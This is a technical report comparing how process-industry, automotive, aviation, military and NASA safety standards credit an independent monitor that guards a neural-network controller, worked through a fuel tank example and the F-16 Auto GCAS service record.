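The tank now overflows six times as often as the owners will tolerate, mostly because of a fault unrelated to the network. Improving the shutdown function to 10⁻³ would reduce the total to 6 × 10⁻⁵. So the monitor can replace a safeguard against the network's errors, but the owners may still need that safeguard against other faults.

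The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 also adds requirements when instruments and controls have to supply a risk reduction of 10,000 or more, which is exactly the tank's factor. Kenexis explains that these requirements push owners towards safer processes and more varied safeguards. The tank's owners might accept deliveries only when it has room for the whole load, so that no valve fault could make it overflow. Or they could fit a mechanical float valve, like the one in a toilet cistern, which needs no electronics, so the instruments would have to supply less of the risk reduction.

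### Why a monitor in the control system earns so little

IEC 61511 caps the risk reduction that owners may claim for the ordinary control system, which runs the process from day to day and is not built to the safety standard. The first edition required a factor below 10, and the current one allows up to 10. Lundteigen justifies the cap on the grounds that nobody can argue that an ordinary control system is more reliable than the weakest function that qualifies for SIL 1. To claim a factor above 10, the owners would have to design the whole control system to the safety standard, including the neural network in the tank's case.

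Kenexis describes a protective action that deserves this modest credit. An industrial heater warms a liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes may overheat and burst, so a safety system cuts off the fuel. Because restarting the heater takes a long time, many operators delay the cut-off and let the control system first turn the flame down to a minimum. This usually gives them time to restore the flow without a shutdown. Similarly, the tank's limiter reduces the valve opening before the level reaches the trip point.

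If a control system caused the danger, Lundteigen gives it no credit as a safeguard. A table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) also counts a control system only if it had no part in starting the accident. The current edition of IEC 61511 is a little more lenient. According to Kenexis, it allows two elements of an accident scenario to pass through the control system, including the fault that starts the scenario, because a limit of one seemed too restrictive.

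For the tank, the network's error would count as one element and a monitor in the same control system would count as the other. A high-level alarm on that system would be a third element and would get no credit. The monitor must still be independent of the network's error. If the monitor and the network run on one computer, Lundteigen's zero credit is sensible. If the monitor has its own controller and sensor within the control system, a credit of 10⁻¹ seems defensible. A standby computer that takes over when the main one stops does not provide this independence, as the failure of both NATS servers showed, and Kenexis warns against counting it as redundancy.

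### How reliable the owners may assume the network to be

Training a better network lets the owners buy fewer safeguards only up to a point. IEC 61511 does not let them assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous demands less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years. Kenexis describes the sentence that sets this limit as probably the most argued-over in the standard. Owners who claim a lower rate are in effect treating the controller as a SIL 1 safety system, and would have to develop it as one.

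At the limit, the network would cause 0.088 demands a year, and the safeguards would have to reduce the risk by a factor of about 880 instead of 10,000. A monitor at 10⁻¹ and one other safeguard at 10⁻² would be enough, provided that no other fault required more risk reduction. This is the one case where a monitor inside the control system replaces a full safeguard. But the owners would have to justify the lower rate with about 300,000 hours of real or faithfully simulated operation without a dangerous demand.

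IEC 61508 has similar conditions for leaving a controller outside the safety system. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To…* reproduces the IEC's summary of them. The owners must:

- allow for a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour;
- show that the controller achieves the rate they have allowed for;
- work out all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes;
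- keep it separate from, and independent of, every safety-related system.

Nobody can list the situations in which a neural network will go wrong, but for the tank it may be enough to list what the network can do to the valve. It can open the valve too far, shut it too late or send no command at all, and the cut-off has to handle all of these whatever their cause.

Separating the network from the cut-off matters more, because if they share a computer without adequate isolation, the owners can no longer treat the network as an ordinary controller. They would have to develop it as part of the safety system, which is largely what they bought the monitor to avoid.

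### One level sensor for two safeguards

Suppose that the owners have two safeguards at 10⁻², as the analysis requires, but save money by connecting both to one level sensor. The sensor fails on 5 demands in 1,000, and the remaining parts of each safeguard fail on another 5 in 1,000. Each safeguard on its own still fails on about one demand in a hundred, so tests of either would find nothing wrong. But whenever the sensor fails, both safeguards fail:

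0.005 + (0.005 × 0.005) ≈ 5 × 10⁻³ overflows a year.

The tank overflows once in 200 years, fifty times as often as the target of once in 10,000 years. Almost all of the risk comes from the sensor. To meet the target with a single sensor, the owners would need one that failed on fewer than about one demand in 13,000. Adding a second ordinary sensor would almost certainly be cheaper.

Even a much weaker link between the two safeguards can double the number of overflows. This happens if they have separate sensors but 1 per cent of each one's failures also disable the other, which adds 10⁻⁴ overflows a year. IEC 61511 requires an assessment of such links between safeguards, and between safeguards and the control system. One of its examples is material that plugs a sensor and could also plug a relief valve. On the tank, sludge might jam both the float and the shutdown valve.

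The standard accepts a qualitative assessment, though a difference of 1 per cent would be hard to judge without numbers. It also warns that the first hazard analysis may miss common causes because the engineers have not finished designing the safeguards yet. They may have to repeat the calculation once the design is finished.

*A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) describes a common design with the same weakness. Test equipment watches the main channel and can shut the machine down through a separate output. This makes the machine safer, but faults in the input section of the main channel can still be dangerous.

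### What the standards say about AI controllers

The established safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid its use. The IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in January 2024 to fill part of this gap. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces it. Among other topics, the report covers the use of conventional safety functions to protect equipment that an AI system controls.

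TR 5469 offers a classification by how engineers use the AI:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A | Part of a safety-related system |
| B | A tool for developing a safety-related system |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of separation and control of its behaviour |

It also sorts AI into three classes by how well engineers can assure it. Existing standards are enough for class I, additional methods can fill the gaps for class II, and no adequate methods exist for class III. Deep neural networks are more likely to fall into class II or III.

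At level D, the owners can rely on existing safety standards for any class of AI, and the network may keep learning while it runs. Level C requires training to take place during development, and for class III there is no known way to reduce the risk sufficiently.

The tank's network seems to belong at level C, because the example for that level is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. Isolating the network with a hypervisor, an example of separation for level D, would not be enough on its own to justify level D, because an isolated network can still fill the tank to the trip point. The owners could perhaps argue for level D if the cut-off could tolerate any number of demands, as one at the strict end of SIL 3 could. Otherwise, they need some evidence about the network, at least about its demand rate.

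TR 5469 favors a system that can tolerate the AI's failures over one that depends only on better AI. Either a conventional backup or an output limiter can be enough. But simple limits may be so tight that the AI ends up imitating the limiter. Barrier functions are less restrictive but do not actively return the plant to safer conditions, so the suggested remedy is to use them to decide when a conventional controller should take over.

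The certification company Nemko points out that this is guidance, not mandatory requirements. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. According to ISO/IEC, the examples part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. None of the three parts appears to have been published by late 2026. The approach is likely to survive, because the scope of the guidance part, as given in the *New Work Item Proposal* from the British standards body BSI, still includes conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe.

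### Whether a monitor only moves the burden

A monitor arguably changes what the owners must prove. They no longer have to show that the network is safe, but they have to show that the monitor, its sensor and its valve work, and that their failures are independent of the network's. Winther and Fredriksen, who favour this approach, accept that it requires developing the monitor and documenting the extra independence.

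The monitor's unneeded interventions can also cause harm. Fowler subtracts this new risk from a safety function's benefit:

actual risk reduction = greatest possible reduction − loss from failures to act − new risk from wrong actions.

Suppose the tank supplies cooling water to a reactor. If the monitor shuts the inflow needlessly once in ten years, and one such shutdown in a hundred leads to a reactor accident, the monitor causes 10⁻³ accidents a year, ten times the rate of overflows the owners were willing to tolerate.

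The "greatest possible reduction" in Fowler's formula leaves out dangers that even a working monitor could not prevent, such as a leak that bypasses the inflow valve. The probability of failure in the owners' table must also account for these dangers.

But the burden is much lighter once it moves from the network to the monitor. Brazendale (1995) observed that complex computer systems have so many failure modes that nobody can test them fully. A simple monitor can avoid this problem. If the level sensor has 4,096 possible readings, and the monitor only compares each reading with 9.80 m, a tester can try them all. A network that reads ten such sensors has about 10³⁶ possible inputs, which is too many to test.

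Two safeguards also reduce the amount of testing needed. To show at 95 per cent confidence that the network alone causes no more than 10⁻⁴ overflows a year, the owners would need about 30,000 years of operation without an overflow. With two safeguards, they would need three years without a dangerous demand from the network and about 300 successful demands on each safeguard.

This reply is convincing for a float switch and a valve, but less so for a monitor that has to recognise pedestrians. Even for the tank, the short test programme does not show whether the two safeguards fail independently. Testing the pair together to 10⁻⁴ would take about 30,000 demands, so the owners will have to support the claim of independence mainly from the design.

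## How a monitor changes the rigour demanded of the network in cars, aircraft and weapons

Engineers who build cars, aircraft and weapons grade their software instead of multiplying its failure probabilities, because software doesn't wear out at a known rate. The grade sets how thoroughly they must specify, check and test a component. Under the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide for US military projects, engineers estimate a probability for the accident as a whole but need not estimate one for the software that might contribute to it.

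An independent monitor can lower the grade that a neural network needs, by an amount that depends on the industry. To compare industries, suppose that a small version of the tank holds fuel aboard a lorry, an airliner, a warship and a spacecraft in turn. The network sets the inlet valve, and a monitor with its own computer and level switch shuts a second valve when the tank is nearly full. An overflow would start a fire that could kill people.

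### Cars: splitting the requirement

The road vehicle standard, ISO 26262, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to the strictest, D. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (up to 3), how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (up to 4), and how hard it is for people to avoid that harm (up to 3). The standard gives the resulting level in a table, but adding the three ratings gives the same answer. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management (QM). If the lorry's fire gets the top rating on all three, the requirement "the tank must not overflow" is ASIL D.

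A network solely responsible for this requirement would have to meet ASIL D. If a monitor is sufficiently independent of the network, engineers may split the requirement between the two, which the standard calls ASIL decomposition.

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | D + QM, C + A, or B + B |
| C | C + QM, or B + A |
| B | B + QM, or A + A |
| A | A + QM |

If A to D count as 1 to 4 and QM as 0, the levels of the two parts always add up to the original level. Each part must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself. If one part does the normal work and the other is a safety mechanism, the safety mechanism should get the higher level, since it is usually smaller and simpler.

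For the lorry, the obvious choice is D + QM, with the monitor at D and the network at QM. This places almost no reliance on the network, whose developers need only ordinary quality management as far as overflows are concerned. B + B would be much harder, because the network would have to meet ASIL B and safety would depend on two moderately well-developed parts not failing in the same situations, which is difficult to show.

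The split only reduces the effort spent on avoiding design mistakes in one part. Engineers still integrate and test the combined system to ASIL D, and they write the network's grade as QM(D) as a reminder of the original level. The usual target for random hardware failures also stays the same, at fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for the whole function.

The D + QM split works easily for the tank because shutting a valve is safe. But a monitor that disconnected a steering network on a motorway would leave the car without steering unless a backup controller took over. That controller would have to share the ASIL D requirement with the monitor, so only the network would be cheaper to develop.

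### What counts as sufficient independence in a car

Engineers must support every split with a dependent failure analysis, which covers common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which a fault in one part spreads to the other. Preventing cascading failures is called freedom from interference. Independence also requires preventing common-cause failures.

A hypervisor provides freedom from interference but not full independence, since the network and the monitor still share a chip. The hypervisor would also have to meet ASIL D, because the monitor depends on it.

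The analysis starts from a list of ways parts can be linked, such as shared resources, shared inputs, identical components and shared development mistakes. On the lorry, the engineers might find that the two level sensors sit side by side and that fuel sloshing on a long bend misleads both. They would have to move one sensor, or show that the effect always makes the readings too high, which would shut the valve early. If they could not do either, the split would be invalid and the network would return to ASIL D. Running the same program on two computers does not normally justify a split.

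ISO 26262 sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient" independence, so two assessors could disagree about the same design. Failure rates can still be used to identify a bad design. In the earlier tank example, parts shared by the network and the monitor caused 10⁻⁶ missed interventions per hour. If those were random hardware failures, their rate would be 100 times the ASIL D target.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

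ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a neural network can open the valve at the wrong moment while working exactly as trained. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, for instance because a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI in road vehicles.

It gives developers a process for deriving safety requirements for the AI component, managing the training data, testing the trained model, arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable and watching the system after sale. Its design measures include redundancy and monitoring. It doesn't permit any new splits, so a network with an ASIL D monitor still relies on ISO 26262 for its lower grade.

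The fuel tank's monitor is conventional, so ISO/PAS 8800 makes little difference to the overflow argument. It matters much more if the monitor has to recognise pedestrians with its own neural network. That monitor would have to meet the ASIL D requirement, and its developers would need all the evidence about data and performance that the split had made unnecessary for the main network.

### Aircraft: lowering one member's level

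Civil aircraft engineers follow ARP4754, a guideline from the standards organisation SAE International. They assign a development assurance level according to the worst effect of an error: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for none. If an effect requires errors in two independent parts, they can choose between two arrangements.

| Worst effect | One part alone | Full level for one part | Reduced level for both parts |
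|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A, and at least C for the other | B and B |
| Hazardous | B | B, and at least D for the other | C and C |

A fuel fire on the airliner is catastrophic, so the monitor could be developed to level A and the network to level C. Engineers cannot reduce the levels further by dividing the parts again, because at least one part must be at level A or two at level B, however many parts there are.

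The network's level also depends on the worst thing it can do alone, because a monitor lowers the level only for the harm it prevents. If the network can starve an engine by keeping the inlet valve shut, and the assessors class this as hazardous, it needs level B even if the monitor prevents every overflow.

ARP4754 distinguishes functional independence from development independence. Two functions are independent if they differ enough that the same mistake in the requirements is unlikely to affect both. The network and the monitor probably qualify, since their tasks are so different. Development independence concerns the software and hardware that carry out the functions. It would be lost if the network and the monitor shared sensor-reading code, because a fault in that code could affect both. The shared code would then need level A.

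If two teams write different programs to the same requirements, only the programs can have reduced levels. The shared requirements still need level A.

Engineers must also look for physical causes that could make both the network and the monitor fail. They check what is installed in the same area, what a burst tyre or a fire could damage, and what the two parts have in common in their design, manufacture and maintenance. For example, a single fire could destroy the wiring of both parts if it runs side by side.

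### Why level C is still hard for a network

DO-178C, the main guideline for aircraft software, has 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. Going from A to C removes only nine of the 71, though level C also requires much less independent checking.

At level A, tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the monitor shuts the valve when the level is too high or the sensor has failed, three tests are enough: one with neither condition true, one with only the first true and one with only the second true. Level C requires only that the tests execute every statement in the program.

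A network can easily pass this test and still be untrustworthy. Its program is mostly multiplications and additions, and a single input may execute nearly every line. Its behaviour depends on the trained weights, which the test barely examines. Level C also requires developers to trace the code to detailed requirements, but nobody derived the weights from such requirements. Level D drops most of this work, so a network that could at worst contribute to a hazardous failure is easier to approve than one that could contribute to a catastrophic failure.

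The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) advises programme offices that neural networks and similar "complex functions" (a term also used in ASTM F3269) typically do not meet all the software verification expectations in MIL-HDBK-516, the service's handbook of airworthiness criteria. It says the offices may therefore need special architectures and tailored criteria, and recommends consulting the service's airworthiness specialists early. The advisory does not prescribe a monitor or offer a lower standard for a network that has one.

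Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues proposed one such architecture in *Bridging the Gap* (2023). They consider network controllers difficult or impossible to certify under the handbook's 2014 edition, so they built an assurance argument around a network with an active set invariance filter, a limiter that picks the nearest safe command. The argument shifts much of the burden of assurance to the filter, but someone still has to accept the tailored criteria.

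The Air Force published a new edition, MIL-HDBK-516D, on 29 May 2026, according to *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026), a post by the consultancy Dayton Aerospace. The new edition separates the checks needed before flight testing from those needed before operational use. The 2022 advisory covers all versions of the handbook, so the new edition does not by itself make the advisory obsolete.

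### Civil rules still in preparation

A standard written for machine learning could replace the objectives that fit networks badly. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been developing one since 2019, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, slides on SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

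The first edition will concentrate on networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. Many controllers instead learn by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, as the pendulum and spacecraft networks in earlier sections did. EUROCAE plans a separate report, due in June 2027, on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. Even if the standard appears on time, a manufacturer whose controller learns this way will probably still have to agree its own methods with the regulator.

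The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency published this first proposal in November 2025, closed the comment period in March 2026 and had not yet responded to the comments by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

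According to a quotation in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA intends to base assurance requirements on how much authority an AI system has and how badly its failure could affect safety. In principle, a monitor that can overrule the network limits the network's authority. But EASA's first proposal covers AI that assists or works with people. A network that runs the fuel system with no person involved would probably belong to Level 3, "advanced automation", which EASA has so far explored only in a draft concept paper. That paper also covers reinforcement learning.

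*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, also describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Weapons: control category and severity

US military projects use MIL-STD-882E. Engineers give each software function a control category based on how much control it has and what could stop it. They combine this category with the severity of the worst accident the function could contribute to, which gives a criticality index from 1 (most demanding) to 5. The index sets the "level of rigour", the list of analyses and tests that the developers must complete.

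A catastrophic accident is one that could kill or permanently disable somebody, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause lesser permanent injuries, put at least three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. The table shows how the category of the warship's network would depend on the design of the fuel system.

| Control category | Fuel system | Index if catastrophic | Index if critical |
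|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Nothing can detect the network's error and intervene in time | 1 | 1 |
| 2, semi-autonomous | An independent monitor has time to shut a second valve | 1 | 2 |
| 3, redundant fault-tolerant | Something else must complete the network's command, and redundant, independent mechanisms guard against each hazard | 2 | 3 |
| 4, influential | The network only supplies information that operators may use, without having to act on it to prevent an accident | 3 | 4 |
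| 5, no safety impact | The network has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 |

Adding one monitor moves the network from category 1 to category 2. If an overflow could kill somebody, the index stays at 1, so the network needs just as much rigour as before. The monitor reduces the required rigour only for accidents classed as critical.

To lower the rigour demanded of the network when the possible accident is catastrophic, the designers have to reach category 3. They could make the network's command to open the valve ineffective until a separate conventional controller confirms it, then add an independent high-level switch and an overflow pipe to a spare tank. Where category 2 ends is debatable. A monitor that cuts the valve's power at a high level and one that supplies power only below that level can be almost the same circuit, but the second sounds more like completing a command. Since the category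 affects months of work, an independent reviewer should probably decide.

Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, recommend aiming for category 3. Index 1, unlike index 2, requires analysis of the code, including modified condition/decision coverage or an equivalent, and they think a trained network probably could not complete all the tasks index 1 requires. Unless better methods appear, they consider reducing the AI's safety significance the most effective way to gain confidence in it.

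Nagy and Sivapragasam's test case is a fictional pair of robots that deliver hazardous packages. Near the destination, an image-recognition network takes over navigation and identifies the recipient. Giving a package to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. They want designers first to explain why conventional software could not do the job, and then to document whether a person or conventional technology could check the network. For example, a lock that opened only with the recipient's code would prevent some mistakes that the network could not detect.

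Category 3 solves only part of the problem, because index 2 still requires analysis of the software's requirements, architecture and design. Nagy and Sivapragasam list as an open question what such analysis means for a network that even its developers don't fully understand. If the developers don't complete the index 1 tasks, MIL-STD-882E requires them to record the software's contribution to the risk as high. For incomplete index 2 tasks, they must record it as serious, the next level down. The programme manager must then pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

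According to the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, engineers reach the index by listing every function and considering what happens if it fails to occur, works incorrectly, occurs out of sequence or occurs at the wrong time. For the fuel valve, closing five seconds late may be worse than not opening at all. The worst consequence sets the severity, regardless of any safeguards, so a monitor can change only the control category. To lower the severity as well, the designers would have to change the system, perhaps by moving the tank away from the engine.

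The guide also requires engineers to analyse hazards deeply enough to show that no single failure can cause an accident. However, the category definitions do not specify a separate analysis of dependent failures like the one in ISO 26262. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) suggests using the car standard to fill in details that the military standard lacks. Engineers would have to be careful about borrowing the D + QM split, since it demands far less rigour of a network with one monitor than the military table does.

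Opinions also differ somewhat on whether a network should have a failure probability. In the slides for their conference talk *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA) of Artificial Intelligence/Machine*, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) compare a network with a trained person, whose success at a critical task is a matter of likelihood. This comparison is closer to the process industry's approach and fits poorly with a scheme that needs no probability for software.

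MIL-STD-882E dates from 2012 and remains in use. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that the Defense Department issued a change in September 2023 to address harm to civilians, and that a working group then identified 62 gaps in the standard. A new edition, 882F, would follow only if officials decided to keep and revise the standard, and none appears to have been published by December 2026. The US Air Force (2026) still bases its software categories on 882E in a supplement of 1 May 2026 for one of its test organisations, but labels them with letters instead of numbers.

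### Spacecraft: counting inhibits

NASA has traditionally controlled hazardous functions by counting inhibits. An inhibit is a physical interruption between an energy source and the function it drives, such as an open relay between a battery and an explosive bolt, or a closed valve between a propellant tank and a thruster. Under the payload safety rules that NASA wrote for the Space Shuttle and later adapted for the International Space Station, a function that could cause a catastrophe by operating at the wrong time needs three independent inhibits, and one that could cause a critical accident needs two. Inhibits are independent if no single credible failure or event can remove more than one.

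A software monitor can therefore control an inhibit, but it is not one itself. Suppose the spacecraft's tank could burst if overfilled, and three valves in series separate it from the supply. If the network's computer can open all three, one error can remove every inhibit, so the second and third valves add no protection against the network.

Under the Shuttle rules, when a computer actively controlled a system that could cause a catastrophe, at least one of the three methods of preventing the catastrophe had to be independent of that computer system. Other computers could provide the remaining two only if they were independent and each ran separately developed instructions. A monitor could therefore count as one method if it had its own computer, its own program and control of the second valve. A mechanical valve that closes under pressure could be another.

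The Shuttle rules were not written for trained networks, so they don't settle whether the network's control of the first valve could count as the third safeguard. A cautious assessor would not count it, because the network is the part most likely to cause the overfilling. The designers would then need a fourth valve or some other protection, such as a relief valve.

NASA's current software rules support the same approach. Under *SWE-134*, no single software event may start an identified hazard, and the software must check the necessary conditions before a safety-critical command and respond to a fault in time to prevent harm. *SWE-023* adds an analysis to confirm that software does not undermine the independence of inhibits or redundant hardware. For example, two communication paths are not redundant if both pass through one component, and one sensor reading should not be enough to trigger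 a critical sequence.

These rules apply to software that contributes to a hazard as well as software that controls one, so adding a monitor does not exempt the network. NASA also lists full test coverage of safety-critical code and a limit of 15 on cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of independent paths through the code. Developers who miss either target must explain the risk. A network's program may contain very few branches, so it could meet both targets and still fill the tank at the wrong time.

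### The same controller under each scheme

The table assumes that an overflow could kill people, that the network cannot cause other serious harm, and that the monitor is conventional software.

| Field | Effect of the monitor on the network's rigour | Effect on the number of other safeguards | Evidence of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process plants | Little direct effect | Can replace one | Assessment of common causes and links to the control system |
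| Cars | ASIL D to QM | None set by the split | Dependent failure analysis |
| Civil aircraft | Level A to level C | None set by the levels | Independent functions and development, plus a common-cause analysis |
| US weapons | Index stays at 1, or falls to 2 with further independent mechanisms | More needed for the lower index | Evidence that the mechanisms are independent for each hazard |
| NASA spacecraft | No automatic reduction | Can supply one of the required controls | Evidence that no single failure removes two inhibits |

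The differences partly reflect what happens after a monitor acts. A lorry can stop, so one very rigorously developed monitor may be enough. An airliner has to keep flying on the equipment that still works, and with a weapon there may be only one chance to prevent an accident. But the differences are too large to be explained by this alone. For the same fuel tank, the network would need almost no special evidence on the lorry, but would have to meet nearly all the software objectives on the airliner.

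The grades also depend little on how often the network makes mistakes. If retraining made the lorry's network request an overflow every day instead of once a year, its grade would still be QM and the monitor's would still be D, whereas a process plant's owners would have to recalculate their risk. The monitor's target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour covers random hardware faults even with daily demands, but it doesn't cover a design mistake that the old network never exposed. The lorry's manufacturer should therefore count the monitor's interventions after every update.

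## Tests, trials and service records

A count of interventions is also evidence about the monitor, as long as somebody counts the times it failed to act. Each occasion on which it should have acted is a trial. If a monitor has succeeded n times and never failed, and future demands resemble past ones, its owners can be 95 per cent confident that its probability of failure on demand is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

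For large n this is about 3/n, which is why the tank's cut-off needed about 300 successful demands to support a claim that it fails at most one demand in a hundred. Real machines may take decades to experience that many demands, because a monitor guarding a good controller seldom has to act.

### Twelve years of automatic pull-ups

Auto GCAS, which pulls F-16 fighters out of dives, has been in service since 2014. The controller it guards is a human pilot, not a neural network. The US Air Force wanted it because three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths came from unintentionally flying into the ground, according to Air Force statistics quoted in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

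In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from above 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. A voice in the cockpit warned the pilot, and the instructor shouted "recover" over the radio three times. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 ft above the ground. Lockheed Martin adds that the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder, so the recovery was not entirely automatic.

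Lockheed Martin counts 12 such saves, which spared 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli division gave the same figures when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2 December 2026). Lockheed Martin's page does not include the number of crashes the system failed to prevent or how often it pulled up needlessly.

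Even if the system has never failed, 12 successes are too few to rule out a failure probability of up to 22 per cent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths of this kind. That may be right, but the saves so far cannot confirm it, since a system that failed one time in ten would still have a 28 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Confirming the 98 per cent figure would take 149 saves without a failure. At the average rate so far of one a year, the Air Force would not reach that number until the 2160s.

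The count has also grown unevenly. It stood at 10 aircraft and 11 pilots in 2020, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. The system saved ten aircraft in its first six years and two in the next six, although the Air Force had planned to extend it to more F-16s from 2020. If each save were equally likely to fall in either period, the chance of two or fewer in the second would be about 2 per cent. Pilots may be getting into trouble less often, or the published count may be incomplete.

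### What counts as a save

Counting saves requires judging whether the aircraft would have crashed without the system, and those judgements can differ. The F-22 fighter carries a simpler version of the system, which tries to keep the aircraft above a minimum altitude set by the pilot. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three F-22 incidents. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts one.

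| Incident | What the system did | Lowest point | Lockheed Martin's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Mexico, December 2016 | Sounded an alert at 1,540 ft, and the pilot recovered | 1,430 ft above the sea | Not a confirmed save |
| Alaska, June 2020 | Took over at 13,520 ft above sea level | About 2,600 ft above the ground | Save |
| Pacific, March 2021 | Took over at 4,520 ft | 1,730 ft above the sea | Not a confirmed save |

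In the 2016 incident, the aircraft was losing 9,400 ft a minute and would have hit the water about ten seconds after the alert. The Safety Center reasoned that the pilot was disoriented and would probably not have noticed. But ten seconds is long enough to glance at an altimeter, and a pilot who did so would have recovered without the alert. Lockheed Martin could not run its usual analysis because the F-22's version records too little data. It relied instead on a Defense Department safety office, which examined the mishap reports, interviewed the pilots and confirmed only the Alaska save.

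The tank's owners would face the same question after every trip, because if the cut-off shuts the valve at 9.80 m, the network might have shut it a moment later anyway. They can answer it better than the Air Force can, by recording the network's commands after the trip without sending them to the valve and simulating how the tank's level would have changed.

### Known limits of Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS compares a predicted flight path with stored terrain data, so it depends on accurate position and orientation data for the aircraft. In December 2023, an F-16's navigation system and its backup both failed in bad weather off South Korea, and the pilot ejected safely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024) summarises the investigation.

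The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) describes an earlier accident that killed the pilot of an F-16 flying over Michigan on a dark night in December 2020. The aircraft's satellite navigation was not tracking any satellites, so the pilot switched off the inertial system to realign it in flight, and lost the attitude display that normally appears straight ahead. The aircraft entered cloud, rolled to as much as 135 degrees, dived at over 600 knots and hit the ground 12 seconds after the pilot's last radio call. The board blamed the pilot's disorientation and listed the degraded satellite navigation as a contributing factor.

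Both accidents show how a fault in the navigation system could mislead a pilot and deprive a ground-collision system of its data at the same time, though neither is evidence that Auto GCAS failed. The chance that the safeguard fails when the pilot needs it would then be much higher than its overall failure probability, as with the tank's float switch in foam.

The F-22's fixed floor doesn't account for terrain. If the pilot sets it at 1,000 ft above sea level, it offers no protection against a 3,000 ft hill.

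Some fighters do not have the system. All active F-22s and nearly all the Air Force's F-35As had it when Popular Science asked, but only about two thirds of its F-16s did. Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026 and then asked the US Air Force to speed up work on the system for Taiwan's fleet, according to *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. Taiwan and the United States have been testing new flight-control software since July. The US Navy is about to start fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, as Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026) reports.

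The designers worried about unneeded interventions from the start. Air Combat Command, which runs most US fighter units, requires Auto GCAS to activate only when a collision would otherwise follow. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights*, Lieutenant Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who directed the F-35's test force, said the first priority was that the system do no harm, because it could itself cause an accident. He also told pilots not to treat it as a crutch. A pilot who flew lower because the system was there would be misusing a safeguard, as happens when a network learns to rely on its limiter.

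### What carries over to a network

According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery begins when the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The prediction and the pull-up don't depend on who or what is flying, so both could work the same way for a network. The service record is less applicable to networks, because it depends on how often pilots need help and what they do when they fail.

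If 600 F-16s each fly 200 hours a year, 12 saves in 12 years would be one save every 120,000 flying hours. If Auto GCAS failed on 2 per cent of demands, an F-16 would hit the ground because of such a failure once every 6 million hours. An F-16 flown by a neural network that dived towards the ground once every 100 hours would hit it once every 5,000 hours with the same system on board.

An unconscious pilot is also an easy case for the system to handle. The 2016 dive was steep but steady, so a prediction a few seconds ahead was accurate. A faulty network might roll the aircraft back and forth at full deflection just above the trigger height, and each reversal would change the predicted path. Designers would have to test the system against such commands, because pilots are unlikely to have produced many of them.

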